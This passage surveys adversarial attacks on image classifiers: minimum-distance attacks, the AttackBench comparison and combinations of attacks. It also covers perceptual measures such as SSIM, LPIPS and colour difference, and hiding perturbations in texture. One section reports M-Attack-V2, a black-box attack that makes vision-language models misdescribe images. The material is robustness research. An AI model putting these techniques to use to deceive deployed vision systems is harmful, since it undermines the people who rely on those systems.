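A much simpler way to shrink the perturbation is to stop the attack as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. In the four-pixel example, PGD crosses on its third step, and stopping there reduces the L2 distance from 0.20 to 0.15. The overshoot can't exceed the length of the last step, so smaller steps reduce it.

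Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PGD-Imp*, combine this early stop with steps that start near zero and grow steadily. They tested the two changes separately on ResNet-50, with a budget of 2 brightness levels out of 255:

| Version of PGD, up to 100 steps | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 2.44 |
| With growing steps | 1.75 |
| With the early stop | 1.60 |
| With both | 0.86 |

The early stop alone removes about a third of the distance. The two changes work well together because the attack usually stops while its steps are still small, and probably also because of rounding. PGD-Imp rounds the image to whole brightness levels before each check of whether it fools the model. With the standard settings, a budget of 8 levels over 100 steps, the attack stops after 34 steps on average. By then, a pixel value that every step pushed in the same direction has moved by about 0.9 of a level,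 which rounds up to one. A value whose gradient kept changing sign has moved less, and rounding restores the original if the change is less than half a level.

At these settings PGD-Imp fooled ResNet-50 on every image, with a mean L2 distance of 0.89 and no value changed by more than one level. Li and colleagues compared it with three attacks designed around human perception, and it did better than all three on SSIM, LPIPS and L2 distance. They conclude that extra techniques for hiding a perturbation may be unnecessary if the perturbation is small enough. However, they didn't compare it with DDN or FMN, and PGD-Imp still moves values by the sign of the gradient, which is a poor direction for minimizing L2 distance. DDN's mean of 0.36 on ImageNet suggests that shorter perturbations are possible, but the comparison is rough because DDN was tested on a different network and different photographs.

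### Comparing the attacks under one query limit

Papers that introduce an attack usually test it on their own choice of models, settings and running time. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to remove these differences. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their software wraps the model and counts every pass. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without making progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found at any point, because some implementations return the last one instead.

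The benchmark scores an attack from its robust accuracy curve, which gives the share of images that the model still classifies correctly at each perturbation size. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner. The optimality score is

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

where:

- ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images
- A is the area under the attack's curve, from zero to ε₀
- A* is the area under the curve obtained by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any attack found
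- ε₀ is the size at which that best curve reaches zero

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly and the smallest perturbations found for them have sizes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Then ε₀ is the largest size, 0.3, and A* is the average, 0.2. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3 has an area of 0.217, so it scores (0.3 − 0.217)/(0.3 − 0.2), or 83%.

The score depends heavily on the hardest image. If the third image needed a perturbation of 3 instead of 0.3, and the attack found it, the same excess of 0.05 on the first image would give a score of 99%. Two attacks that both score in the high nineties can therefore differ noticeably on ordinary images.

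On CIFAR-10 under L2, DDN and line-searched APGD share first place with an average of 92.9%. Next come the version of APGD that tries several wrong labels (92.2%), PDGD (91.7%), which adjusts the perturbation and the weight on misclassification together, and FMN (90.8%). DDN took well under half as long as APGD. The averages hide large differences between the five networks:

| Optimality under L2, % | DDN | APGD | FMN | ALMA | DeepFool |
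|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 67.2 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 57.6 |
| Adversarial training, calibrated confidence | 97.9 | 96.6 | 93.7 | 62.5 | 27.1 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 83.2 | 92.8 | 81.2 | 37.6 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial training, extra data | 96.6 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 50.0 |
| Average | 92.9 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 76.0 | 40.6 |

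DeepFool's average is only slightly above the 37.9% of a one-step gradient attack with a line search. It makes roughly 250 forward and 250 backward passes, compared with nearly 1,000 of each for DDN, and it cannot improve a perturbation once the label changes. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size.

The benchmark also shows that an attack's score can depend heavily on its implementation. On CIFAR-10 under L1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original implementation and about 26% in the ART library. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, which uses up the queries before the line search can reach small budgets. On ImageNet under L2, APGD scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in the original code. The library's default loss was a ratio of logits, while the original used cross-entropy.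 These gaps are larger than most differences between good attacks, so a new attack can appear to beat an old one just because the comparison used a poor implementation of the old one.

### Combining attacks

No attack in AttackBench matches the best result on every image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore combine several attacks, keep the smallest perturbation for each image, and study how to divide a limited number of queries among the attacks. They used 30 defended models (20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet), choosing the combinations on 17 and testing them on the other 13.

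They also added their own attack, APGDmin, which turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack. It adjusts the budget for each image during a single run, instead of running APGD ten times with different budgets. It estimates the first budget from the score and gradient, shrinks it towards the best distance after a success and enlarges it after a failure, as FMN does. It scales the step size with the budget and, at set checkpoints, halves the step size and restarts from the closest adversarial example so far.

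A greedy procedure builds each combination. It starts with nothing and repeatedly makes whichever addition improves the average optimality score most per extra query. For L2, it produced the following division:

| Queries per image | Total of 4,000 | Total of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| PDGD | 1,400 | 6,100 |
| APGDmin with the logit-ratio loss | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| APGDmin with cross-entropy | 500 | 1,100 |

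(The totals include restarts from random points and runs aimed at particular wrong labels.)

DDN and FMN were available, but the procedure chose neither for L2. This is consistent with DDN's first place in AttackBench because the combination keeps only the best result for each image. An attack that is good on average adds little if the others already do as well on the same images, and an attack that fails on some images only wastes queries on them. ALMA has a poor average in AttackBench because it does badly on two networks, but it had the highest score on the network trained with extra data.

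AutoAttack, the usual standard for testing defences, is a fixed set of four attacks that measures robust accuracy at one chosen budget. The 4,000-query L2 combination matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality score on 12 of the 13 models held back for testing. Small differences in this score mean little, because Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between results at ten budgets. At AutoAttack's standard budget, which needs no reconstruction, the combination lowered accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack on all 13 models. On one ImageNet model, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the combination with 4,000 queries, and 15.5% with 12,000.

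The advantage depends on how the perturbation's size is measured. Under L∞, for which most defences and attacks have been tuned for years, the 12,000-query combination matched or exceeded AutoAttack at the standard budget on only 5 of the 13 models and was 0.2 percentage points weaker on average.

### Why the smallest perturbation found is only an upper bound

An attack tests only a tiny fraction of the possible images, so even when it succeeds, a closer adversarial example may exist. To establish a lower bound on the distance to the nearest one, we would have to prove that the label stays the same everywhere within some radius.

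A single attack can greatly overestimate a network's accuracy under attack. In a 2018 test, Rony and colleagues ran three attacks on each digit and kept the shortest perturbation. With L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, the measured accuracy of the network trained to resist attack was 93.1% under DeepFool, 73.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 69.9% under DDN. Combining the three lowered it to 67.3%, because even DDN missed closer examples that the others found. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's true accuracy at that perturbation size.

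The optimality score has the same limit, because 100% means equal to the best attack in the pool. If someone adds a better attack, A* falls and the existing scores can fall too. Adding more attacks of the same kind may not expose a weakness they all share. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and warn that their results don't faithfully measure defences that obscure gradients or contain steps without usable gradients.

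Upper bounds also make it hard to rank defences. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence after 4,000 queries if its accuracy curve lies below that of an established defence tested with 12,000, since further queries can only lower the new curve. This rule correctly predicts how the two would compare in a 12,000-query test, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is less robust. The established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

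## Replacing L2 distance with measures of what people see

The perturbation with the smallest L2 distance isn't always the hardest to see. Several attacks therefore keep the optimisation methods from the previous sections but replace L2 with SSIM, LPIPS or a measure of colour difference.

### Equal distances that look different

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, demonstrate the problem with a plain green square of 20 by 20 pixels, with red, green and blue values of 15, 240 and 15 out of 255. They add random noise of up to 15 levels to the green values of one copy and the same noise to the blue values of another. Only the green noise is visible, even though both copies have the same L0, L2 and L∞ distances from the original. The L2 distance is about 0.7 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1.

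The pattern of a change matters as well as its colour. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, write SSIM as a product of two factors:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμ_y + C₁) / (μₓ² + μ_y² + C₁) × (2cov(x, y) + C₂) / (σₓ² + σ_y² + C₂)

Here μ is an image's average brightness and σ is the standard deviation of its brightness, which measures contrast. The covariance, cov, is high when the two images are light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero. SSIM is normally averaged over many small windows, but the four-pixel image from the earlier sections, with values 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, can serve as a single window.

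| Change to the toy image | L2 | L∞ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.994 |
| Move every pixel 0.05 away from the average | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.935 |
| Move every pixel 0.05 towards the average | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.864 |

Brightening leaves the pattern intact. Moving every pixel towards the average makes the first two pixels equal, which erases the edge between them.

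Hameed and György found a similar case in the results of real attacks. The elastic net attack, which minimises a mixture of L1 and squared L2 distance, made a handwritten 3 almost unrecognisable. Their own attack, which limits the loss of SSIM, left the same digit easy to read. The L2 distances were 2.69 and 2.67, and the L1 and L∞ distances were also nearly equal, but SSIM was 0.39 for the elastic net image and 0.58 for theirs.

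Even unaltered images of different digits can be close together. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. An even blend of the two would be 1.6 from each, which isn't much more than the Carlini–Wagner attack's mean distance of 1.36 on MNIST. By L0, L1 and L2, a noisy copy of a digit was farther from its original than two different digits like these were from each other. L∞ did better in this example, but Goodfellow notes that L0 and L1 can do better in others.

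### The evidence of Sharif and colleagues

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) conclude in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance (such as L0, L2 or L∞) is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

A slightly rotated or shifted photograph can look like the original but be far from it in L2 distance. Sharif and colleagues give two examples with 32 by 32 pixels, in which a small rotation and shift changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, about 90 times the Carlini–Wagner attack's mean on photographs of this size. The altered pictures still look almost the same as the originals, and both fooled a classifier.

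Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small distance is enough to make an altered image look like the original. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw original images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the classifier, while staying within distances that earlier attacks had used. No one saw two versions of the same image. If separate groups give an original and its altered version different labels, the two images can't look alike.

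For L0, the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels in each handwritten digit, or roughly 31 of 784. People then labelled only 3% of the digits correctly.

Sharif and colleagues argue that a distance limit alone doesn't rule out images that mislead people. A defence that trains a classifier to keep its label everywhere within the limit may therefore train it to give the wrong answer for some of these images. They also say that this result doesn't mean ordinary adversarial examples are easy to see. The researchers set out to mislead people, which most attacks have no reason to do.

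### Minimising colour difference

Zhao and colleagues replace L2 with CIEDE2000, the International Commission on Illumination's formula for how different two colours look. It describes each colour by its lightness L, its chroma C (how vivid it is) and its hue H, and combines the differences:

ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R )

The weights S_L, S_C and S_H depend on the colours involved and come from large studies of human vision. R corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue. According to Rony and colleagues, a difference below 1 is generally imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close inspection, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. Their ALMA attack can also minimise this measure.

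The formula gives one number per pixel. To score a whole image, Zhao and colleagues take the L2 length of the list of these numbers, written ‖ΔE‖₂. Their first attack, PerC-C&W, minimises

‖ΔE(x, x′)‖₂ + λ · f(x′)

where f is the Carlini–Wagner loss. The tanh change of variables, the Adam optimiser and the slow search for the weight all stay the same. The gradient of the colour term steers the perturbation towards colours and channels in which people notice less.

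Their other attack, PerC-AL, avoids the search for λ by alternating between two kinds of step, an idea from DDN. While the image isn't adversarial, PerC-AL takes a step of fixed length that makes the classifier more likely to be wrong. Once the image is adversarial, it takes a step that reduces ‖ΔE‖₂. After each step, it clips and rounds the image and checks the label again. The perturbation repeatedly crosses the decision boundary, and the attack returns the adversarial image with the smallest colour difference.

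Zhao and colleagues compared PerC-C&W with the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 photographs. Both fooled the classifier, Inception v3, every time.

| Attack and budget | L2 | Largest change, in levels of 255 | Colour difference ‖ΔE‖₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 3 × 100 steps | 1.32 | 8.8 | 160 |
| PerC-C&W, 3 × 100 steps | 2.77 | 14.3 | 150 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 |
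| PerC-C&W, 9 × 1,000 steps | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 |

With the full search, PerC-C&W's perturbations are a third larger in L2 norm, but their colour difference is 41% smaller. With a short search, they are twice as large in L2 norm, and their colour difference is only 6% smaller.

The gain may matter less to a viewer than these percentages suggest. The photographs are 299 by 299 pixels, so dividing the last column by 299 gives the root-mean-square colour difference per pixel. With the full search it is 0.38 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.23 for PerC-C&W, both well below the usual threshold of 1. Some pixels can still exceed the threshold, but most of the image has little visible change left to remove. Zhao and colleagues expect only a modest benefit when the perturbation is small. They expect colour distance to be most useful for high-confidence examples, which need larger changes because they must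 go well past the decision boundary. Colour distance also helps in smooth areas of strong colour, such as a clear sky, where attacks that hide their changes in texture have difficulty.

A better L2 attack also reduces the colour difference. In a further comparison in Zhao, Liu and Larson's *Supplementary Material* (2020), the average colour difference was 54 for the full Carlini–Wagner search, 48 for DDN with 300 steps and 33 for PerC-C&W. DDN closes almost a third of the gap between Carlini–Wagner and PerC-C&W without using any information about colour.

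### Limiting the loss of SSIM

Hameed and György minimise the Carlini–Wagner loss while keeping SSIM above a chosen value. SSIM is awkward to optimise directly, so they set a separate minimum for each of its two factors, which are easier to handle mathematically. Each minimum has a multiplier, a weight that grows while the image falls below the minimum and shrinks while the image meets it. At every step the attack updates the perturbation to reduce the total loss and then updates the multipliers. As in the Carlini–Wagner attack, a search sets the weight on misclassification.

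The attack can start from the original image or from the result of an elastic net attack. The second version improves an existing adversarial example but needs full access to the model.

On a digit classifier trained to resist attack, the elastic net attack and both SSIM attacks succeeded on all or nearly all images. The worst elastic net images were unrecognisable, while every image from the SSIM attacks had an SSIM above 0.5. The SSIM attacks' advantage was mostly in these worst cases. When Hameed and György required a minimum SSIM of 0.8 or lower, all three attacks did equally well. At higher minimums, elastic net did slightly better than the SSIM attack that started from the original image, and the SSIM attack that started from elastic net's result did best.

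The gain was clearer on small colour photographs against the strongest of three defences. When only images with an SSIM of at least 0.9 counted as successes, the SSIM attack succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than the elastic net attack.

Hameed and György also tried a much simpler use of SSIM, without changing the attack. PGD produces a new image at every step, and the last one isn't necessarily the best, so they chose the successful image with the highest SSIM. This raised the success rate by about 6% to 11% when they required an SSIM of 0.8.

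Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, add SSIM to attacks designed for transfer. Despite its name, the framework doesn't reduce the distortion in finished examples. It changes the objective during the attack, which then maximises

loss(x′, y) + λ · (SSIM(x, x′) − T)

where T is the SSIM value to aim for. After each step the framework updates the weight:

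λ ← λ − η · (SSIM(x, x′) − T)

λ rises when SSIM is below T, giving image quality more weight in the next step, and falls when SSIM is above T, giving misclassification more weight. Each image therefore gets its own λ, which makes sense because some images lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. In the researchers' tests, this worked better than a constant λ, and Adam worked better than ordinary momentum.

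The table compares two existing attacks with and without the framework. MI-FGSM adds momentum to repeated FGSM steps, and DIM also randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient. The success rates are for three networks other than the ones used to make the examples.

| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, budget of 16 levels | 92–93% | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| MI-FGSM with the framework, T = 0.92 | 92–93% | 0.92 | 0.33 |
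| DIM, budget of 16 levels | 93–97% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| DIM with the framework, T = 0.92 | 92–98% | 0.92 | 0.24 |

SSIM improves greatly at almost the same success rate. However, the original attacks work within an L∞ budget and do not minimise distance, so they are easier to improve on than a good L2 attack would be. Yang and colleagues chose transfer attacks because attacks with full access to the model already produce images of good quality.

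### Minimising LPIPS

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, compute LPIPS from five layers of an image classifier called VGG:

D(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σₕ,w ‖ωₗ ⊙ (θₗ,ₕ,w − θ′ₗ,ₕ,w)‖²

At layer l, the network represents the image as an Hₗ by Wₗ grid with a list of features θ at each position. The formula subtracts the two images' features at each position, multiplies each difference by a weight ω, and sums the squares. It then averages these sums over the positions in each layer and adds the averages from all the layers.

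The Demiguise-C&W attack minimises λ · D(x, x′) + f(x′), using the Carlini–Wagner loss and the tanh change of variables. Each step needs gradients from two networks, the one under attack and the one that computes LPIPS. Rony and colleagues' ALMA attack can also minimise LPIPS as it runs, while some other methods do so only after an attack has finished.

Demiguise-C&W and the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner both fooled four classifiers on all 1,000 photographs. Demiguise's LPIPS-based perturbations were larger but smoother, and often looked like a change in lighting or contrast. They also survived image processing slightly better in most tests. After JPEG compression, 85.1% of the Demiguise examples still fooled ResNet-50, compared with 82.1% of the L2 examples. On MobileNet-v2, the difference was under one point, and the L2 examples did better when the number of brightness levels was reduced,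 at 84.6% compared with 79.3%.

The evidence on visibility is weaker. Wang and colleagues base their claim that the changes are imperceptible on sample images that they inspected themselves.

### When an attack exploits the measure

An attack that optimises a score tends to make changes that the score doesn't capture, so its images can score well and still look altered. When Wang and colleagues used SSIM in the Carlini–Wagner attack, noise accumulated along the four edges of the picture. This is probably because SSIM compares overlapping windows, and a pixel near the edge belongs to fewer of them, so changing it lowers the score less.

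The results of Yang and colleagues also suggest this. MI-FGSM with a budget of 4 levels and MI-FGSM with the framework at T = 0.96 both have an average SSIM of about 0.96, but the LPIPS distance is 0.15 for the first and 0.28 for the second. The second, which optimises SSIM, also succeeds far more often. That may explain why it makes larger changes, but its SSIM doesn't reflect them. An SSIM of 0.96 is therefore weaker evidence of quality when the attack has optimised it.

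Perturbations may be visible even when SSIM is high. Hameed and György could still see changes in colour photographs with an SSIM of at least 0.95. Attacks could also exploit LPIPS, because a neural network computes it. Gradient descent through that network may find changes that people notice but that barely affect the network's features.

One way to check whether an attack's changes are less visible is to use a measure that the attack didn't optimise. By this test, part of the gain that Yang and colleagues report is real. At nearly equal success rates, their framework reduced LPIPS by 12% for MI-FGSM and by 41% for DIM. The gap between SSIM and its maximum of 1 shrank by 74% and 80%, respectively, so SSIM alone overstates the improvement.

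Returning to L2 doesn't avoid the objection, because L2 weights noise in the green and blue channels equally. An attack that minimises L2 therefore doesn't favour the blue channel, where noise is less visible. Making the perturbation so small that the choice of measure hardly matters can help, as the PGD-Imp results in the previous section suggest.

### Tests on people

Asking people is the most direct check. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) reports that few papers on "unrestricted" attacks, which set no limit on Lp distance, test their claims on people, and that none of those tests gives statistically significant results. It proposes SCOOTER, a standard procedure for such tests.

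*SCOOTER* (2025) applies the procedure using more than 30,000 ratings from online participants. It counts a change as imperceptible only if the ratings of altered and authentic images differ by no more than 0.2. People could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones, even though earlier papers had described the attacks it tested as imperceptible. Wang and colleagues also call their LPIPS attack unrestricted, so the finding is a reason to doubt claims of imperceptibility that rest on a few sample images.

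Attacks with a distance limit can be visible too. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, a transfer-based attack with an L∞ limit that makes a vision-language model describe one picture as if it showed another. The researchers showed people 50 images in random order, half of them altered, and asked them to label each as "perturbed" or "clean".

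| Budget ε, in levels of 255 | Altered images flagged | Clean images wrongly flagged | All images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42% | 2% | 70% |
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% |

In Zhao and colleagues' study, people labelled more than half of all images correctly at both budgets. If the changes were invisible, people would have flagged altered and clean images equally often and labelled only half correctly. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered images passed as clean at ε = 16, although people were looking for alterations. At ε = 8, people missed more alterations and also flagged more clean images.

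The smaller budget also lowered the attack's success rate, from 68% to 44% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but only from 100% to 98% on Grok 4.7.

In a separate test, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. All 40 were altered, so the result ranks the attacks but doesn't measure how often people would notice the changes.

| Attack, all with ε = 16 | L2 distance per brightness value | Picked as most altered | Success rate on GPT-6 Astra |
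|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.057 | 84% | 28% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.060 | 54% | 11% |
| M-Attack | 0.036 | about 30% | 40% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.044 | about 30% | 60% |

All four attacks have the same L∞ budget, so it can't predict their ranking, and L2 distance doesn't predict it well either. SSA-CWA has a slightly larger L2 distance than AnyAttack, yet people picked its images much less often. M-Attack-V2's L2 distance is 22% larger than M-Attack's, but there was no clear difference in how often people picked their images. The test is small, but it suggests that Lp distances can mislead even for ordinary attacks that aren't designed to fool people.

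### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

An attack can look inconspicuous because it often fails. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, show how much this affects comparisons of transfer attacks. With the usual L∞ budget of 16 levels, PGD succeeds only 32% of the time, compared with 96% for a strong transfer attack called OPS, which is why PGD seems much harder to notice, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.155 against 0.293 for OPS.

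It is fairer to run each attack with many budgets, here from 2 to 32 levels, and plot image quality against success rate, so that the attacks can be compared at any given success rate. Stronger attacks need a much smaller budget than PGD to reach a 32% success rate, and at that rate they also score better on the image quality measures. The apparent conflict between transfer and invisibility comes largely from giving every attack the same budget.

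The problem is smaller for the colour and LPIPS attacks in this section because they and their L2 baselines succeeded on every image. The attacks still need to target the same confidence.

Dai and colleagues use this method to test ST, an addition to existing transfer attacks. Repeated gradient steps push many values to the edge of the budget, which produces visible speckles. ST therefore adds a penalty λ‖δ‖∞ on the largest change. This penalty is hard to combine with the budget in one step, so ST handles it through a second list of numbers, v, with one entry for each brightness value. In the standard setting, each round computes

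- δ_new = Π(δ + α · (u − v))
- v_new = Π₁(v + β · (2δ_new − δ))

The direction u comes from the original attack, and Π keeps the perturbation within its budget. Where a value stays far from the original, v builds up and pushes it back. Π₁ limits the sum of the absolute entries of v to λ by shrinking all entries and setting the small ones to zero, which concentrates the correction on the largest changes.

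At a budget of 16 levels, ST reduced MI-FGSM's LPIPS distance from 0.289 to 0.198, while its success rate rose from 42.9% to 44.2%. Across seven attacks, ST reduced LPIPS distance by an average of 17%. The largest single change usually still equalled the budget. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer values reach that limit, which would explain why the images improve although their L∞ distance stays the same.

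Lowering the perturbation budget would also improve image quality, so it matters here too that attacks are compared at equal success rates. MI-FGSM with ST did better than MI-FGSM alone at every success rate tested. At a success rate of about 63%, three attacks designed to be inconspicuous had LPIPS distances of 0.156, 0.162 and 0.320, while OPS with ST had 0.042.

ST doesn't optimise LPIPS or any of the other eight image measures in the study, so it can't exploit their faults the way an SSIM attack exploits SSIM's. This makes the improvement more credible, but Dai and colleagues didn't test it on people, and they call such studies the natural next step. Their average success rates also include the model used to make the examples, along with seven others, so they somewhat overstate how well the attacks transfer.

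## Hiding the change in texture or natural-looking variation

A busy pattern makes a fainter one laid over it harder to see, an effect called visual masking. Noise that is obvious in a clear sky, for example, can disappear in gravel. An attacker can exploit this by putting more of the perturbation in textured areas and less in flat ones.

SSIM already reflects masking to some extent. Take random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five brightness levels out of 255. In gravel with a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise lowers the second factor of SSIM to only 0.995. In a nearly flat sky with a standard deviation of 0.01, it lowers the same factor to 0.73. (C₂ has its usual value of 0.0009 here.)

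Image and video compression also rely on masking and remove more detail where people are least likely to miss it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, borrow a model from that field to estimate how large a change must be before people notice it at each pixel:

JND = TM + LA − 0.3 · min(TM, LA)

JND stands for "just-noticeable difference". TM is the tolerance due to texture, and LA is the tolerance due to surrounding brightness. LA is about 17 levels in black areas, 3 in areas just brighter than mid-grey and 6 in white areas. The last term allows for overlap between the two effects. At each step, the attack changes every pixel by an amount proportional to its JND, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Wang and colleagues designed this for transfer attacks, which need larger perturbations that are harder to hide.

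### A variance map that limits each pixel

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses a simpler measure of texture. It starts from attacks that minimise L0, the number of changed pixels. On one photograph, such an attack succeeded by changing 0.04% of the pixels, but they were clearly visible because nothing limited how much their colours could change.

Their remedy is a separate limit for every pixel. For each colour channel they compute two standard deviations, one over the pixel and its left and right neighbours (σ_h) and one over the pixel and the neighbours above and below it (σ_v). The map value is

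σ = √min(σ_h, σ_v)

and the attack may change the pixel only to

x′ = (1 + λσ) · x, with λ between −κ and κ

The three colour channels share the same λ, so the pixel gets lighter or darker but roughly keeps its colour. The table applies the formula to four grey pixels with κ = 0.4, the value Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10.

| Pixel | Left, pixel, right | Above, pixel, below | σ_h | σ_v | σ | Largest change |
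|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side of a post | 0.20, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.283 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint texture | 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.097 | 0.020 |
| Gravel | 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.082 | 0.125 | 0.286 | 0.069 |

The formula takes the smaller of the two values to protect straight edges like the post's. Brightness varies a lot across such an edge but not along it, and a single altered pixel would make a visible nick. Diagonal edges don't get this protection, because brightness there varies both horizontally and vertically. The square root makes the map less strict, which gives the attack more pixels to work with. The gravel's smaller standard deviation is almost nine times that of the faint texture, but its map value is only about three times as large.

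Croce and Hein's main attack needs only the model's scores. It first lightens and darkens each pixel by its limit, one pixel at a time, and ranks these changes by how far they move the scores towards a wrong label. It then tries random combinations of the changes, choosing higher-ranked ones more often. It starts with two pixels and adds more until the label changes.

The limits make the attack much weaker. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 88% accuracy, the version without limits reduced accuracy to 2.2% by changing at most 10 pixels. With the variance map, the attack could change up to 100 pixels but reduced accuracy only to 52.4%. A gradient-based version reduced accuracy to 27.6% but always changed all 100 pixels. Croce and Hein call the changes imperceptible based on sample images, but they did not test this with viewers.

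### Weighting the whole perturbation

Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images Using Perceptual Distance Minimization*, use the same map for attacks that change every pixel. (The minimisation in the title is a separate method for finished examples.) They divide the map by its own L2 length,

V = σ / √(sum of σ² over all pixels)

and after each step of the attack they multiply the perturbation by V. This takes no tuning, because there is no κ to choose.

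If the four pixels in the table are the whole image, V is 0 for the sky and the post, 0.32 for the faint texture and 0.95 for the gravel. FGSM with a budget of 0.05 changes all four pixels by 0.05, for an L2 distance of 0.10. Multiplying each change by V gives 0, 0, 0.016 and 0.047, which reduces the L2 distance to 0.05.

The formula itself causes this reduction. The squared values of V add up to 1, so a weighted FGSM perturbation in one colour channel has an L2 length equal to the budget, whatever the image size. Without weighting, the length is the budget times the square root of the number of pixels. In a 299 by 299 pixel photograph, weighting makes the perturbation 299 times shorter, ignoring clipping.

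Karli and colleagues found that the weighted attack succeeded considerably less often than the ordinary attack at the same strength. To compare the two fairly, they increased the weighted attack's strength until the success rates were within half a percentage point of each other.

In multi-step attacks, the weighting also compounds, because each step multiplies the whole accumulated perturbation by the weights again. At a pixel with a weight of 0.5, three steps of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 0.0875 instead of 0.3. Weights in a real photograph are usually far smaller, so if the attack follows the published algorithm literally, little of the perturbation carries over from one step to the next.

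The table gives results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. I-FGSM is FGSM repeated in small steps.

| Attack, network and success rate | LPIPS × 100, ordinary | LPIPS × 100, weighted | L2, ordinary | L2, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ResNet-50, 60% | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| FGSM, Inception v3, 60% | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| I-FGSM, ResNet-50, 90% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| I-FGSM, Inception v3, 90% | 1.19 | 0.71 | 1.08 | 1.29 |
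| Carlini–Wagner, Inception v3, 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

For FGSM and I-FGSM, weighting reduces LPIPS by roughly a quarter to a half while L2 rises, as expected from masking. The reduction is smaller on CIFAR-10, only 7% for I-FGSM at a 90% success rate. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on Inception v3, weighting raises L2 without improving LPIPS. Karli and colleagues report an improvement for that attack on ResNet-50, but they print identical figures for CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet photographs, probably because of a copying error.

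All these LPIPS distances are small. The largest in the table is 0.012, while the MI-FGSM examples in the previous section ranged from 0.15 to 0.38. Halving such a small distance may make little difference to a viewer.

Karli and colleagues also tried Croce and Hein's limits with FGSM and I-FGSM. Weighting gave a lower LPIPS distance at every success rate they tested. It didn't help with some pictures, such as those of an umbrella and a flag, presumably because large areas of plain colour leave few places to hide a perturbation.

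Human ratings provide some evidence that using variance helps. *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images* (Clements and Lao) adds a variance filter to PGD. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), 86 people rated the resulting damage to ImageNet photographs at 1.58, compared with 2.24 for ordinary PGD at the same success rate.

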